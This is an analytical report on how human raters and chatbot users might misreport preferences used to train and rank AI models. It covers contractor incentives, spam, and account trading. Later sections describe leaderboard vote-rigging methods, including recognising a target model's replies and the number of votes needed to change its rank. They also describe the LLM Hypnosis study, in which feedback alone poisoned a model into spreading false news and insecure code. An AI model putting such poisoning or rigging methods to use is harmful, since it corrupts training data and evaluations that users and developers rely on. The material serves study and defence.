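Knowing how the others had voted removed the risk. When the informed members knew only the others' preferences, 47% of them submitted a different kind of false ranking, with their second choice at the top. That choice was already the likely winner, and many said they wanted to avoid something worse. A developer who looked only for exaggerated support for a favourite would miss these false rankings.

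Kube and Puppe suggest that about half is an upper limit on how often people would manipulate in practice, because real votes are more complicated. That limit is doubtful where people have more than €1.50 at stake or somebody tells them how to vote. The rate also depends on the voting rule. *Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (Bassi, 2015) compared three systems and found sincere votes most common when people named a single option and least common under the Borda count.

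The closest experiment for ratings and budgets is in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021). Its 120 participants, in groups of five, divided 100 units of money among three projects. Each person was assigned an ideal division and earned more the closer the group's result came to it. When the result was the average of the proposals, people tended to submit extreme proposals, at least where the best extreme was easy to identify. Truthful proposals were more common under a rule based on medians.

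But many people also submitted false proposals under the median rule, often because doing so made no difference to the result, so a false answer is poor evidence of successful manipulation. A few participants could have gained by misreporting under this rule, but none of them worked out how. The fact that a rule can be manipulated is therefore poor evidence that people are manipulating it.

None of these studies found annotators misreporting to steer a deployed AI model. The experiments concern trees and small cash payments, and the rater who gives a false 0 is hypothetical. The closest evidence is from a contractor who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst responses, but this is one person's account to a journalist, and it does not establish that the labels changed the finished model. The experiments show that ordinary people sometimes misreport when it benefits them, and that they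 do so more when they can see how it would. Finding out how common this is among annotators would require studying annotators themselves.

### Changing what an answer can achieve

The simplest experiment is to tell a random half of annotators that their labels on certain items will train the model, and the other half that their labels on the same items will be used only to study disagreement. Both statements should be true, because annotators who discover that the developer lied about the stakes will have little reason to believe what it tells them later.

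Carelessness pulls results towards an even split, so movement away from an even split needs another explanation. In the earlier 60–40 example, A's share rises to 80% once the 20 tactical voters have nothing to gain. If people also take less care and pick the wrong response 10% of the time, A's share still rises, to 74%. But if the original 60–40 split was sincere, the same carelessness would lower A's share to 58%.

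A better version keeps the stakes high for everyone but changes which lie would help. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, point out that someone who wants a public good may overstate what they would pay if the total of all answers determines whether it is provided, but understate it if their answer determines their own bill. Suppose a company asks users to rate a chatbot's features. It tells half the users that the most popular features will stay, and the other half that those features will move to a paid plan. If people rate their favourite features highly under the first announcement and poorly under the second, they are probably responding to how the ratings will be used.

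Answers can change with their stated use for innocent reasons. Zawojska and Krawczyk cite research suggesting that people who think a survey will decide policy may answer from a sense of responsibility for others instead of their own preferences. An annotator might personally prefer a blunt medical answer but choose a cautious one for the public. Before calling this misreporting, the developer should check whether the question asked what annotators like or what the model should do.

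People may also doubt that a promised change will happen. *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk* analyses respondents who state a lower value for a policy because they expect the authorities to fail to deliver it. In its simplest model, someone who would pay $100 for a guaranteed benefit, but sees only a 60% chance of getting it, states $60. Anyone unaware of that doubt would see the answer as tactical understatement. The developer can ask people how likely they think the change is.

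The developer should also ask annotators whether they believed the announcement, since survey wording often fails to convince people that their answers matter. But the main comparison should be between the groups as randomly assigned, because people who say they believed the announcement may have had different preferences from the start.

As another test, the developer can show a random half of the annotators a running tally of how the responses are doing. A tactical voter can use the tally to identify their favorite's leading rival and rank it lower, but honest annotators in the minority have no reason to change their rankings this way. If the tally makes people rank the leader higher, they may be conforming to the majority or, like many of Kube and Puppe's participants, protecting an acceptable result.

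Comparing public with private answers is less useful for detecting strategy. A false vote influences the model just as much when it is secret, so a strategic annotator need not change it. If the answers differ, the cause is usually embarrassment, politeness or pressure from colleagues. The comparison is more informative when an organiser is telling people how to vote, because secrecy prevents the organiser from checking that they obeyed. The developer needs to use both sets of answers in the same way to know whether visibility or influence caused the difference.

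### A worked test of averaging against a median

In an invented example, a developer asks 400 annotators to rate one response from 0 to 10 and randomly divides them into two groups of 200. It tells one group that it will use the average of their ratings and the other that it will use the median. In the averaging group, 60 people (30%) give a rating of 0 or 10, compared with 24 (12%) in the median group.

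The difference is 18 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{200} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{200}} \approx 0.040$$

or 4.0 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 26 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 50 people in each group, the same percentages would give an interval from about 2 to 34 points.

If announcing the median made nobody more extreme, the rule caused about 36 of the 60 extreme ratings in the averaging group, and the other 24 would have occurred anyway. The test can't identify which ratings the rule caused, so deleting all 60 would remove about two honest or unrelated ratings for every three the developer wanted to remove. Such evidence supports changing the rule for everyone, but not expelling particular annotators. It also doesn't prove that the 12% in the median group were sincere, because some people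 give false answers even when they can't gain from them.

The extra extreme ratings might not be strategic either. An explanation of the median may take longer and make people more thoughtful, or it may lead them to think that a strong opinion will be ignored. The developer can reduce this problem by giving both groups explanations of similar length and checking whether people understood them.

Before announcing the rule, researchers can also ask each person what rating they expect others to give. Someone who honestly rates a response 3 but expects an average of 6 has a reason to exaggerate, while someone who honestly rates it 6 and expects a 6 does not. If averaging makes both groups' ratings more extreme by the same amount, the explanation is probably wording or mood. If it mainly affects people who expect others to disagree, and their ratings move away from the average they expect, strategic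 misreporting becomes much more likely.

The rule may also affect who answers. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, ran a field experiment to test whether the participation rate differs between an average and a median. A developer should therefore announce the rule only after people have agreed to take part, and report how many in each group then drop out.

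A test of this size would miss a small campaign, even though 3% of annotators could decide a close contest. If 15% of people gave extreme ratings under averaging and 12% under the median, the developer would need about 2,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Suspicious patterns in existing labels

A developer that can't run an experiment may have to look for signs of strategic misreporting in the labels it already has, but the most obvious signs all have innocent explanations.

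| Sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would favour strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ratings | A strong opinion, or a habit of using only the ends of the scale | The person uses the middle of the scale when others are likely to agree with them |
| A close rival ranked below plainly worse responses | The rival has a serious fault that most people missed | The person ranks the same rival higher when their favourite is not competing |
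| Many accounts giving the same answers | A shared need, workplace or source of information | The accounts change their answers together when the winning tactic changes |

Burying a rival is especially easy to mistake for expertise. A pharmacist may rank a popular, well-written answer last because it recommends a dangerous dose. To check, the developer could tell the pharmacist that it has removed their favourite answer, then ask them to compare the popular answer with a poor but harmless one. A pharmacist who objected to the dose should still reject the popular answer, but one who was voting tactically would no longer have a reason to. Asking the pharmacist what is wrong with the popular answer would be quicker, and other experts could verify the fault.

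People also submit false rankings when they have no strategy. In Kube and Puppe's experiment, about a quarter of the people who knew only their own preferences submitted a false ranking. A follow-up in which nobody knew anyone else's preferences gave similar results, and some participants' comments suggested that reporting the truth had felt like doing nothing.

False rankings submitted for no strategic reason can easily outnumber manipulative ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of annotators have the motive and knowledge to manipulate, and half of them do. If a quarter of the other 90% submit false rankings for non-strategic reasons, then 5% of all rankings are manipulative and 22.5% are false for other reasons. Fewer than one in five false rankings would be strategic, even if the developer identified every false ranking correctly.

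Accounts that act together raise a separate problem, because the people behind them may all be telling the truth. A patients' group can ask its members to rate medical answers, and they may sincerely agree. One person with 20 accounts can also report a real preference 20 times, which gives that person too much influence without any misreporting. Conitzer and colleagues use the term "false-name-proofness" for a rule under which nobody can benefit from using several accounts. The developer can look for shared devices or payment details to check whether the 20 accounts belong to one person, though families and libraries share devices too. If they do belong to one person, the developer can count that person once without deciding whether the answers were sincere.

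## Do paid contractors have a reason to misreport?

Most paid contractors have little reason to steer the model they are rating and a strong reason to finish each item quickly. To misreport strategically, a person must care what the model learns, believe that their answer can affect it, and know which false answer would help. Contractors often don't meet all three conditions, though some do.

### What contractors know about the model

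AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier, a platform owned by the data-labelling company Scale AI, and for its competitors. Outlier gives its clients and projects code names, and most workers don't know who the client is. One said that the company strictly forbids them to discuss their suspicions. Workers who don't know whose chatbot they are rating have no obvious reason to want it biased in a particular direction.

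It is harder to find out whether contractors think their labels matter. Some of Google's raters apparently did not know what their ratings were for. A contractor who ranked model outputs for Meta through Mercor, another supplier of AI trainers, told Business Insider that managers "kept stressing how happy the client was". That is encouraging, but a contractor can't tell from it what the labels changed.

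Knowing which lie would help is the hardest condition to meet. The leaked guides that reporters have described cover how to judge a response, not how the developer combines the judgements. A contractor who sees one prompt at a time also can't tell which response is close to winning, so ranking a response lower than it deserves to help another one win would be mostly guesswork. Cruder lies, such as always picking the worse response or the one more favourable to a political party, don't require this knowledge.

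Contractors know much more about how they get paid. AlgorithmWatch describes a British worker on $15 an hour who spent 36 hours on paid tasks and 12 on unpaid training, for an effective rate of at most $11.25 an hour. On some Outlier projects, a worker who runs out of time on a task gets nothing for it. One of Google's raters, in the Guardian report that Casilli reposted, had to complete dozens of tasks a day within ten minutes each. Under these conditions, a worker benefits immediately from hurrying a label, while any benefit from changing the model is remote and shared with everyone else who uses it.

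### Contractors who do have a stake

Some contractors know which product they are working on. Contractors on Project Lily, whose guides Cox obtained, rate replies to real ChatGPT users. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so many of these contractors probably use it and would like it to suit them. They choose tasks from a dashboard but see the user's prompt only after choosing, which makes it harder to seek out a favourite topic.

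Others may be helping to automate their own jobs. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026) describes contractors who wrote realistic tasks from fields such as agriculture and aviation. One said, "We all were aware that we were basically training AI to replace us." A pilot in that position could gain from a model that is bad at flying, but only if enough other pilots also did the work badly on purpose, and each of them would earn more by doing it well.

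Contractors can also have a political motive to misreport. The xAI tutors who thought their guide favoured right-wing beliefs knew who the client was and which way it wanted to move the model. A tutor who objected could have deliberately misapplied the guide, although none who spoke to reporters said they had.

Some people take the job because they dislike the technology. A writer for The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, was both horrified and fascinated by generative AI and applied out of a "know-your-enemy impulse". A company therefore cannot assume that its trainers want the product to succeed, although this kind of curiosity is not sabotage.

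Contractors may also develop a grievance on the job. One Outlier worker in India spent about three days comparing pairs of AI answers and earned roughly $20 to $30, but the company suspended the account and paid nothing. Wilkins reported that companies such as Mercor scrapped thousands of contracts and restarted the work at much lower rates. An aggrieved contractor might try to damage the model or might stop trying, and only the first is strategic misreporting. To tell these apart, a developer could check whether an annotator's labels become systematically wrong or random after a pay cut.

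Finally, a contractor might secretly work for somebody with an interest in the results, such as a company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products. No such case has been documented among the contractors described here, but it would be easy to attempt because the trade in accounts means that developers often don't know who is doing the work.

### How much one contractor can change

Suppose that 40 contractors contribute equally, so each supplies 2.5% of the labels, and that response A wins 55% of its comparisons with B. One contractor now votes against A every time. If everyone else continues to choose A 55% of the time, its win rate becomes

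$$0.975 \times 55\% = 53.6\%$$

In general, a contractor or group with a share $s$ of the labels lowers a win rate of $p$ to $(1-s)p$. To reverse the result they need

$$s > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

which is 9.1% when $p$ is 55%. Three of the 40 contractors would leave A just ahead, with 50.9%, while four would reduce it to 49.5%.

These figures assume that the developer weights all labels equally, that nobody detects the false ones, that there are enough labels to ignore chance, and that the dishonest contractors would otherwise have voted like their colleagues.

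The effect on the reward model is larger than the change in win rate suggests. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, a 55% win rate gives A a lead of 0.20 in score, and 53.6% gives it a lead of 0.15, so one contractor has removed more than a quarter of the lead. If the system originally produced A and B equally often and the developer optimises at $\beta = 10$, training still favours A, the majority's choice, but makes it about 4.3 times as common as B instead of 7.4 times.

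A contractor's influence depends heavily on the size of the pool. The Guardian reported that Google's "super raters" grew from 25 people in 2023 to almost 2,000, and some OpenAI projects have more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. The table applies the same assumptions to pools of those sizes and to an invented panel of five specialists.

| Pool | One person's share | A's win rate falls from 55% to | Largest majority one person can overturn |
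|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 54.99% | 50.01% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 54.97% | 50.03% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 53.6% | 51.3% |
| 25 | 4% | 52.8% | 52.1% |
| 5 | 20% | 44.0% | 62.5% |

A contractor's influence depends on how many people label the same kind of question, which may be far fewer than work on the whole project. If only five people rate answers about aviation, one of them can turn a 60% majority into a minority on that subject. Such specialists may also have more to lose by misreporting. The Straits Times' *AI and the new Mechanical Turk* (2026) notes that Mercor offers US$80 to US$120 an hour for people to evaluate AI work in journalism or finance, and few would risk that income to change a chatbot slightly.

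Contractors rarely contribute equally. A worker in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that some people stay up all night to grab new tasks as they appear. If one of the 40 contractors does four times as much as each of the others, that person supplies 9.3% of the labels and can reverse A's 55% majority alone. The developer should calculate each person's share of the labels on each topic before estimating how much one dishonest person could change the result.

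### Spam, borrowed accounts and chatbots

The documented cases mostly concern money. The largest is Scale AI's work for Google, which Landymore describes in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, drawing on a report by Inc. magazine. According to internal documents, Scale's "Bulba Experts" programme was supposed to use subject specialists to train Google's AI, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded it with gibberish, wrong information and text generated by GPT.

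Many of the spammers got paid anyway, and some who were caught disguised their location and came back. A former manager said that Scale once "dumped 800 spammers" into one team. Scale disputed the report and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers, so it is unclear how much of the material Google used. The motive is clearer, because former workers described people who lacked the required degrees and submitted rubbish for the money, and nobody described an attempt to make Google's model behave in a particular way.

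Scale's response could have changed the model more systematically than the spam did. Memos called for excluding contributors from countries including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such a ban removes honest contributors as well as spammers, so the data loses the judgements those honest contributors would have given on questions where countries differ.

Contractors also have a financial reason to trade accounts. Outlier pays according to local wages, so an account registered in Canada is worth more than one registered in Kenya. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to AI-training accounts, some of them fake. In AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a Kenyan worker says that the Canadian owner of an account gives him half of its earnings. Another man claimed to manage a team of workers and complained that Outlier had blocked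 40 of his accounts. When the reporters tried to buy an account, the seller took $100, asked for $50 more and never handed over the account.

As the Kenyan worker pointed out, people who rent accounts may do careful work, since poor work gets accounts suspended and ends the income. His labels could all be sincere, but the dataset would record them as Canadian. A test for hidden context requires comparing countries, so a developer who ran one on this data would misread the result. The person who runs 40 accounts is a greater concern because he could also tell all his workers how to vote, although nothing in AlgorithmWatch's report suggests that he wanted to.

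Chatbots have given contractors another shortcut. Benja (2026), in *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI*, relays New Scientist's finding that many people paid to train advanced models use chatbots to do the work, against company rules. In extracts posted by the forum user Infrapink, one trainer says that only "the sloppiest of users" get caught. Another used AI against the rules at Outlier and was then promoted to a job that included catching others who did the same. He looked for chatbots in screenshots that monitoring software took of workers' desktops at random intervals.

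Contractors on OpenAI projects told Cox in September 2026 that dismissals for using AI were common. One dismissed contractor had used it to save effort, explaining, "I just needed a little boost". Cox also found that reviewers of contractors' work are not allowed to use automatic AI detectors, which are unreliable according to their instructions. Instead, they look for signs such as repeated words and unusually fast work, and they must not tell contractors what made them suspicious. The Straits Times reported that Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, has tried tracking cursor movements and asking questions that an AI agent could probably answer but a human could not.

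Contractors who rely on the same chatbot can do more damage than those who click at random, because their labels share its bias. If a tenth of the labels came from a chatbot that always preferred B, they would reverse a 55% majority for A. Four saboteurs in a pool of 40 would have the same effect, but the contractors using the chatbot would not have planned it.

Only one documented case clearly involves an attempt to influence a model. In that case, a contractor told Cox about choosing the worst responses. At other times the contractor paid no attention and chose at random, which only saved effort. Cox quotes the contractor as saying "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse", though the contractor doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too.

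The known cases suggest that pay is the more common motive. But they probably leave out contractors who lie about a single policy, since attention checks don't catch them, so we can't tell how rare that kind of lying is.

### Paying for correct answers to known questions

A company can pay a bonus to contractors who do well on items with known answers, instead of dismissing those who fail attention checks. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analysed how contractors would respond. They used a principal-agent model, which economists use when an employer cannot observe how hard someone works.

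The company first sets a base wage, a bonus and a test. The contractor sees these terms and chooses a level of effort, $\theta$, between 0 and 1. In one version of the model, the contractor judges each item carefully with probability $\theta$ and otherwise flips a coin. The company estimates $\theta$ from the contractor's answers to $n$ known items and pays the bonus if the estimate passes the test. More effort improves the chance of a bonus, but each increase is more tiring than the last, so the contractor chooses the level that best balances the two.

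A longer test might solve the problem if contractors' effort were fixed, because the chance of a wrong verdict on a contractor would then fall exponentially as the company added items. If 25 items left a 10% chance of error, for instance, 100 items would leave roughly 0.01%.

But contractors can respond to a more accurate test by working closer to the pass mark. Suppose that careful answers to known items are always right and the pass mark is 80%. A contractor who wants a 95% chance of the bonus can then behave as follows:

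| Known items | Accuracy the contractor needs | Share of items judged carefully |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89% | 78% |
| 100 | 85.5% | 71% |
| 400 | 83% | 66% |

With a short test, the contractor needs to work harder than the pass mark requires to guard against bad luck. A long test removes the bad luck, and so the reason for the extra effort. The company can raise the pass mark to restore the effort it wants, but the contractor will then be working near the mark again, where passing depends partly on chance. Contractors who dislike risk will want extra pay to accept that chance.

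The main result of Liu, Cai and colleagues is that, under the best contract of this type, the company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

Going from 25 items to 100 reduces this quantity by 58%, far less than the thousandfold improvement in the example with fixed effort. There is also a proof that no pass-or-fail bonus based on such a test can guarantee a faster rate in every case. The proof assumes that contractors are rational, understand the contract and find each extra unit of effort harder than the last. Contractors who don't know the pass mark may be more careful, but they may also resent a test whose rules they can't see.

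The analysis implies that the known items should look like the rest of the work and have clear answers, since a contractor who gets a close call "wrong" may just have different taste. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using an existing reward model to pick the pairs on which it is most confident. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model agreed with the human label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident. They recommend that human experts then check the selection, which seems necessary because some honest people chose the other response even on these pairs.

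They tried this with 90 workers recruited through Prolific, comparing disguised items with obvious ones that included an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Workers who answered every known item correctly were more accurate on the ordinary items, and this difference was larger for the disguised items, so those were better for identifying careful workers. This result doesn't show whether a bonus makes careless workers try harder.

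None of this deters strategic misreporting, because the contractor in the model chooses only how hard to work. Known items need clear answers, so they are least likely to cover contested topics.

### How rewards for agreement distort honest answers

When there are no known answers, a company may be tempted to check contractors' answers against each other. This can give contractors a reason to report something they don't believe, even if they have no wish to influence the model.

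Suppose that a contractor earns a bonus $b$ if their label matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. The contractor prefers B but thinks that a share $q$ of colleagues will choose A. An honest answer earns $(1-q)b$ on average and a false one earns $qb$, so lying gains

$$b(2q - 1)$$

With a bonus of 10 cents and $q$ at 70%, that is 4 cents per item. Anyone who expects a majority for A earns more on average by reporting A, whatever their own opinion. If a group's honest opinions split 60–40 for A and everyone knows it, all the labels would be A. Pairwise agreement would rise from 52% to 100%, and the company would probably take that as a sign of good data.

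The shared expectation can also be wrong. For example, 55% of contractors might prefer the shorter response, while every contractor expects the others to pick the longer one. They all then choose the longer response and earn the bonus, and nobody finds out that most of them preferred the shorter one. Paying contractors to match the majority vote creates the same problem.

There is little public evidence on how many companies pay directly for agreement, but weaker versions of the incentive are easier to find. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors partly by their agreement with its researchers, and on its later projects some contractors review the work of others. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among the problems of American data workers. A contractor who may lose the job and doesn't know the standard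 has good reason to give the answer they guess the reviewer will like.

Known items can create this pressure too. If an existing reward model selects them and nobody checks its choices, contractors may learn to give the answers that model would give. A new model trained on their labels would then reproduce the old one's preferences, and the human labels would appear to confirm them.

The harm from rewarding agreement depends on what the company asked for. If contractors are supposed to apply the same written standard, predicting a colleague's answer is nearly the same as applying the standard, as long as most colleagues apply it correctly. If the company wanted personal opinions, rewarding agreement gives contractors a reason to misreport the opinions it is paying for.

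To test for this, the company can pay a random half of its contractors a flat rate and the other half a bonus for agreement, and have both groups judge the same items. If A wins 60% of the labels in the first group and 85% in the second, the bonus is probably making people conform. The bonus might also make them more careful, so the company should also give both groups some items with obvious answers. If both groups are equally accurate on those items, greater care is unlikely to explain the 25-point difference.

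## Misreporting in feedback from users

People who rate a chatbot's replies as they use it are not paid for their ratings and have no quota. But they will keep using the model their ratings help shape, so they have a stake in the result that many contractors lack. The company also knows less about them, since anyone can open an account and one person can open several.

### How a click reaches a model or a ranking

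OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two ways users' clicks affect ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, the company scores each response on several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. In April 2025 it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Clicks also help decide whether the company releases a new version. A small group of users tries the version first, and OpenAI looks at their thumbs ratings, their choices between replies shown side by side, and how they use the product.

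Outsiders can't work out how much one rating counts, because OpenAI did not publish the weight of each signal. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models, so the April signal may have expanded an existing use. In 2026 the company said it had taken users' feedback about GPT-4o's warmth into account when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

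Side-by-side votes also feed public rankings. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names. Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula. Under its May 2025 policy, Arena also shares vote data with developers who want to improve their models, so a vote meant for the ranking can also be used for training.

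Arena's ranking matters commercially. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that every major lab uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion by October 2026 and that it claimed tens of millions of visitors a month.

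### Which users have a reason to misreport

Thumbs ratings and leaderboard votes differ mainly on the second of the three conditions for strategic misreporting, whether people believe that their answers count.

| Condition | Thumbs ratings in a chatbot | Votes on a public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about the outcome | Many users do | Developers, fans and gamblers do |
| Believes the answer counts | Uncertain, since the effect is invisible | Likely, since the ranking is public |
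| Knows which lie would help | Easy for a crude lie, such as marking down every reply from an unwanted model | Easy once the voter recognises the favoured model |

Users have different ideas about what happens to their feedback. In interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), a study of what people disclose to chatbots, eight participants thought the system used their input to judge how satisfied they were, and another ten thought their input became training data. Of those ten, eight expected it to change the model for everybody and two expected it to change only their own version.

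If users think a rating adjusts only their own chatbot, they do best by rating honestly, because a false rating would bring them more of what they dislike. A user who expects to change the model for everybody could have a reason to lie, but will never find out whether the lie worked, because OpenAI's updates combine many changes and users can't trace a difference they notice to their own rating. Still, a false rating takes almost no effort, so even a small hope of influence might be enough for somebody who cares a great deal.

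Leaderboard voters get much clearer information about what their votes do. Arena's front page invites visitors to join "the community shaping the public leaderboard", and they can watch the ranking change. Some also have money at stake. DeFi Rate reports that the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket will settle bets according to Arena's text ranking on 31 December 2026. Trading on AI prediction markets had reached about $20 million a month in August 2025, according to Raab (2025). One trader made $10,000 in a few hours by betting against GPT-5 after he noticed that other people were misreading a ranking site. Someone with a similar bet could also profit by changing the ranking.

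### What careless and hostile votes do to a leaderboard

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, treated a public set of about 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models as ground truth. They then simulated two kinds of bad voting on 10% of the data and tracked three models. One kind was random votes by people who didn't care, and the other was votes that always favoured a chosen model.

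| Model | Original rank | With 10% random votes | With 10% hostile votes in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 41 | 29 |

Random votes moved one model up five places, moved another down five and left the third in place. The direction varied even for a single model, as Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places when 5% of votes were random but rose five when 10% were. This looks like chance reordering of models with similar scores, which is more likely here because the three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the comparisons. When 10% of votes were hostile, every model moved in the direction the attacker wanted.

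A simple calculation shows why. If a share $s$ of the votes all go against A, its win rate falls from $p$ to $(1-s)p$, as it did with dishonest contractors. Random votes give half of that share back to A, so its win rate becomes

$$(1-s)\,p + \tfrac{s}{2}$$

For a 55% majority, the results are as follows:

| Share of bad votes | A's win rate, random | A's win rate, all against A |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54.75% | 52.25% |
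| 10% | 54.5% | 49.5% |
| 20% | 54% | 44% |

Each hostile vote lowers A's win rate 11 times as much as a random one. The ratio is $p/(p-\tfrac{1}{2})$, so it grows as the contest gets closer, reaching 51 when $p$ is 51%. A site with many careless visitors can protect its ranking by collecting more votes, because random errors leave the order intact when there is enough data. Collecting more votes won't help if hostile votes grow at the same rate.

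An attacker who can choose which votes to alter needs very few to change which model ranks first. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that reversing three selected votes out of 57,477 would replace the top model in an Arena dataset. Deleting five selected votes or adding nine would do the same. Up to 30 random changes barely moved the overall ranking.

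The figure of three votes reflects how close the leading models were more than what a user could do. Visitors can't reverse other people's votes, and even adding the right nine would require control over which models appear. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues counted a change in ranking only if the new gap between the models exceeded the margin of error, they needed 13 times as many vote changes on average. The size of the dataset was a poor guide to how easily its ranking could be changed. MT-Bench, another set of human comparisons, has only 3,355 votes, yet replacing its top model took 46 reversals.

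*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a more realistic estimate. Its simulation used about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker recognised the target model's replies 95% of the time and voted only when the target seemed to be present.

| Change in the target's rank | Votes needed | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
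| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs about 65 conversations for each vote on the target model because the site chooses the models and usually shows two others, and that much traffic is hard to disguise. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to reduce it by also using votes between two other models, which affect the target's rank too. In their tests on about 1.7 million past votes, hundreds of new votes could improve a model's position.

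All these attacks took place offline. Zhao and colleagues did test the live site's bot protection in October 2024. They sent 100 automated queries and were able to vote, but submitted only ties to avoid contaminating the results.

### Defences and their limits

Without defences, the simulated attack would cost about $440, the price of building the software that recognises the target model. That is small compared with the sums people bet on the ranking. But Arena already had some protection, and its developers worked with the researchers to add more.

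By May 2025 Arena's policy listed bot detection on all traffic, an automated check on every chat and vote, a daily limit on votes from each IP address, and a filter for prompts that appeared too often. Arena also delayed publication so staff could deal with problems by hand. It planned to add statistical tests and optional logins, and by November 2026 its front page offered free accounts, which do little to stop one person from opening several.

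*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* estimates that each new prompt would cost an attacker about $2.20 if the site did not count repeated ones. At that price, the 45,000 conversations needed to move a model from second place to first would cost about $99,000. A developer promoting its own model would spend much less, because it could make that model's replies easy to recognise.

Arena can also compare each person's votes with what most people prefer. In the simulations, this exposed attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent, but not those who copied the public ranking instead. The site could catch the second group by publishing a slightly altered ranking and looking for people who followed the alterations, but everyone else would get a less accurate ranking. Comparing votes with majority preferences could also flag honest people with unusual needs, like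 the low-income students in the college example.

Disagreement on individual prompts also does not identify careless voters. Zhao and colleagues gave four committed computer science students clear criteria and unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions, but the students' agreement was low, with kappas between −0.12 and 0.27. A hostile voter can therefore hide by asking questions on which honest people disagree. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing whole rankings instead, since people who differ on single answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall.

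In a note in the 2025 paper, Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. Because it had detection systems, this is some evidence that crude attacks were rare, but a successful attacker would have tried to look like an ordinary user.

### One user's ratings in a laboratory model

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could change the model itself for everybody, rather than just its ranking, using only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary and hostile feedback. They then measured how often it gave a higher probability to a false or insecure answer than to a sound one.

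| What the attacker wanted | Hostile examples | Ordinary examples | Success without the attack | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure computer code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that checked only overall quality would have missed the damage. The attacker had supplied all the feedback on the false claims. Using five times as much ordinary feedback reduced the success of the false news only from 85% to 73%, probably because the ordinary examples concerned other subjects and did little to train the model to reject those claims.

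A test with two possible answers is easy, since a model that picked at random would score 50%. When Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues extended the work in 2026, they also let the model answer in its own words. It repeated the false information about the animal in 11% of answers and the false news in 8%, compared with 65% and 86.7% on the two-choice test. According to the abstract of the extended *LLM Hypnosis*, they also obtained the effect with a second training method. A company would still worry if 8% of its chatbot's answers about the economy repeated invented news, but these rates are far from complete control over what the model says.

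Several features of the experiment made the attack easier than it would be on a commercial chatbot. Hostile examples made up at least 9% of the training data in every case above. One person could plausibly submit a thousand ratings, but that would be only 0.001% of a hundred million. Hilel and colleagues argue that the number of hostile examples matters more than their share, and the small drop from 85% to 73% supports this, but they didn't test the claim at anything close to that scale.

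The ordinary feedback also came from a dataset that Zephyr had already been trained on, so the model had little new to learn from it. Large companies use signals besides thumbs ratings, and they may filter out suspicious feedback. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that such filters might already stop the attack. Their result undermines the assumption that thumbs ratings can change only a model's tone, but it doesn't show that one person could carry out the attack on ChatGPT.

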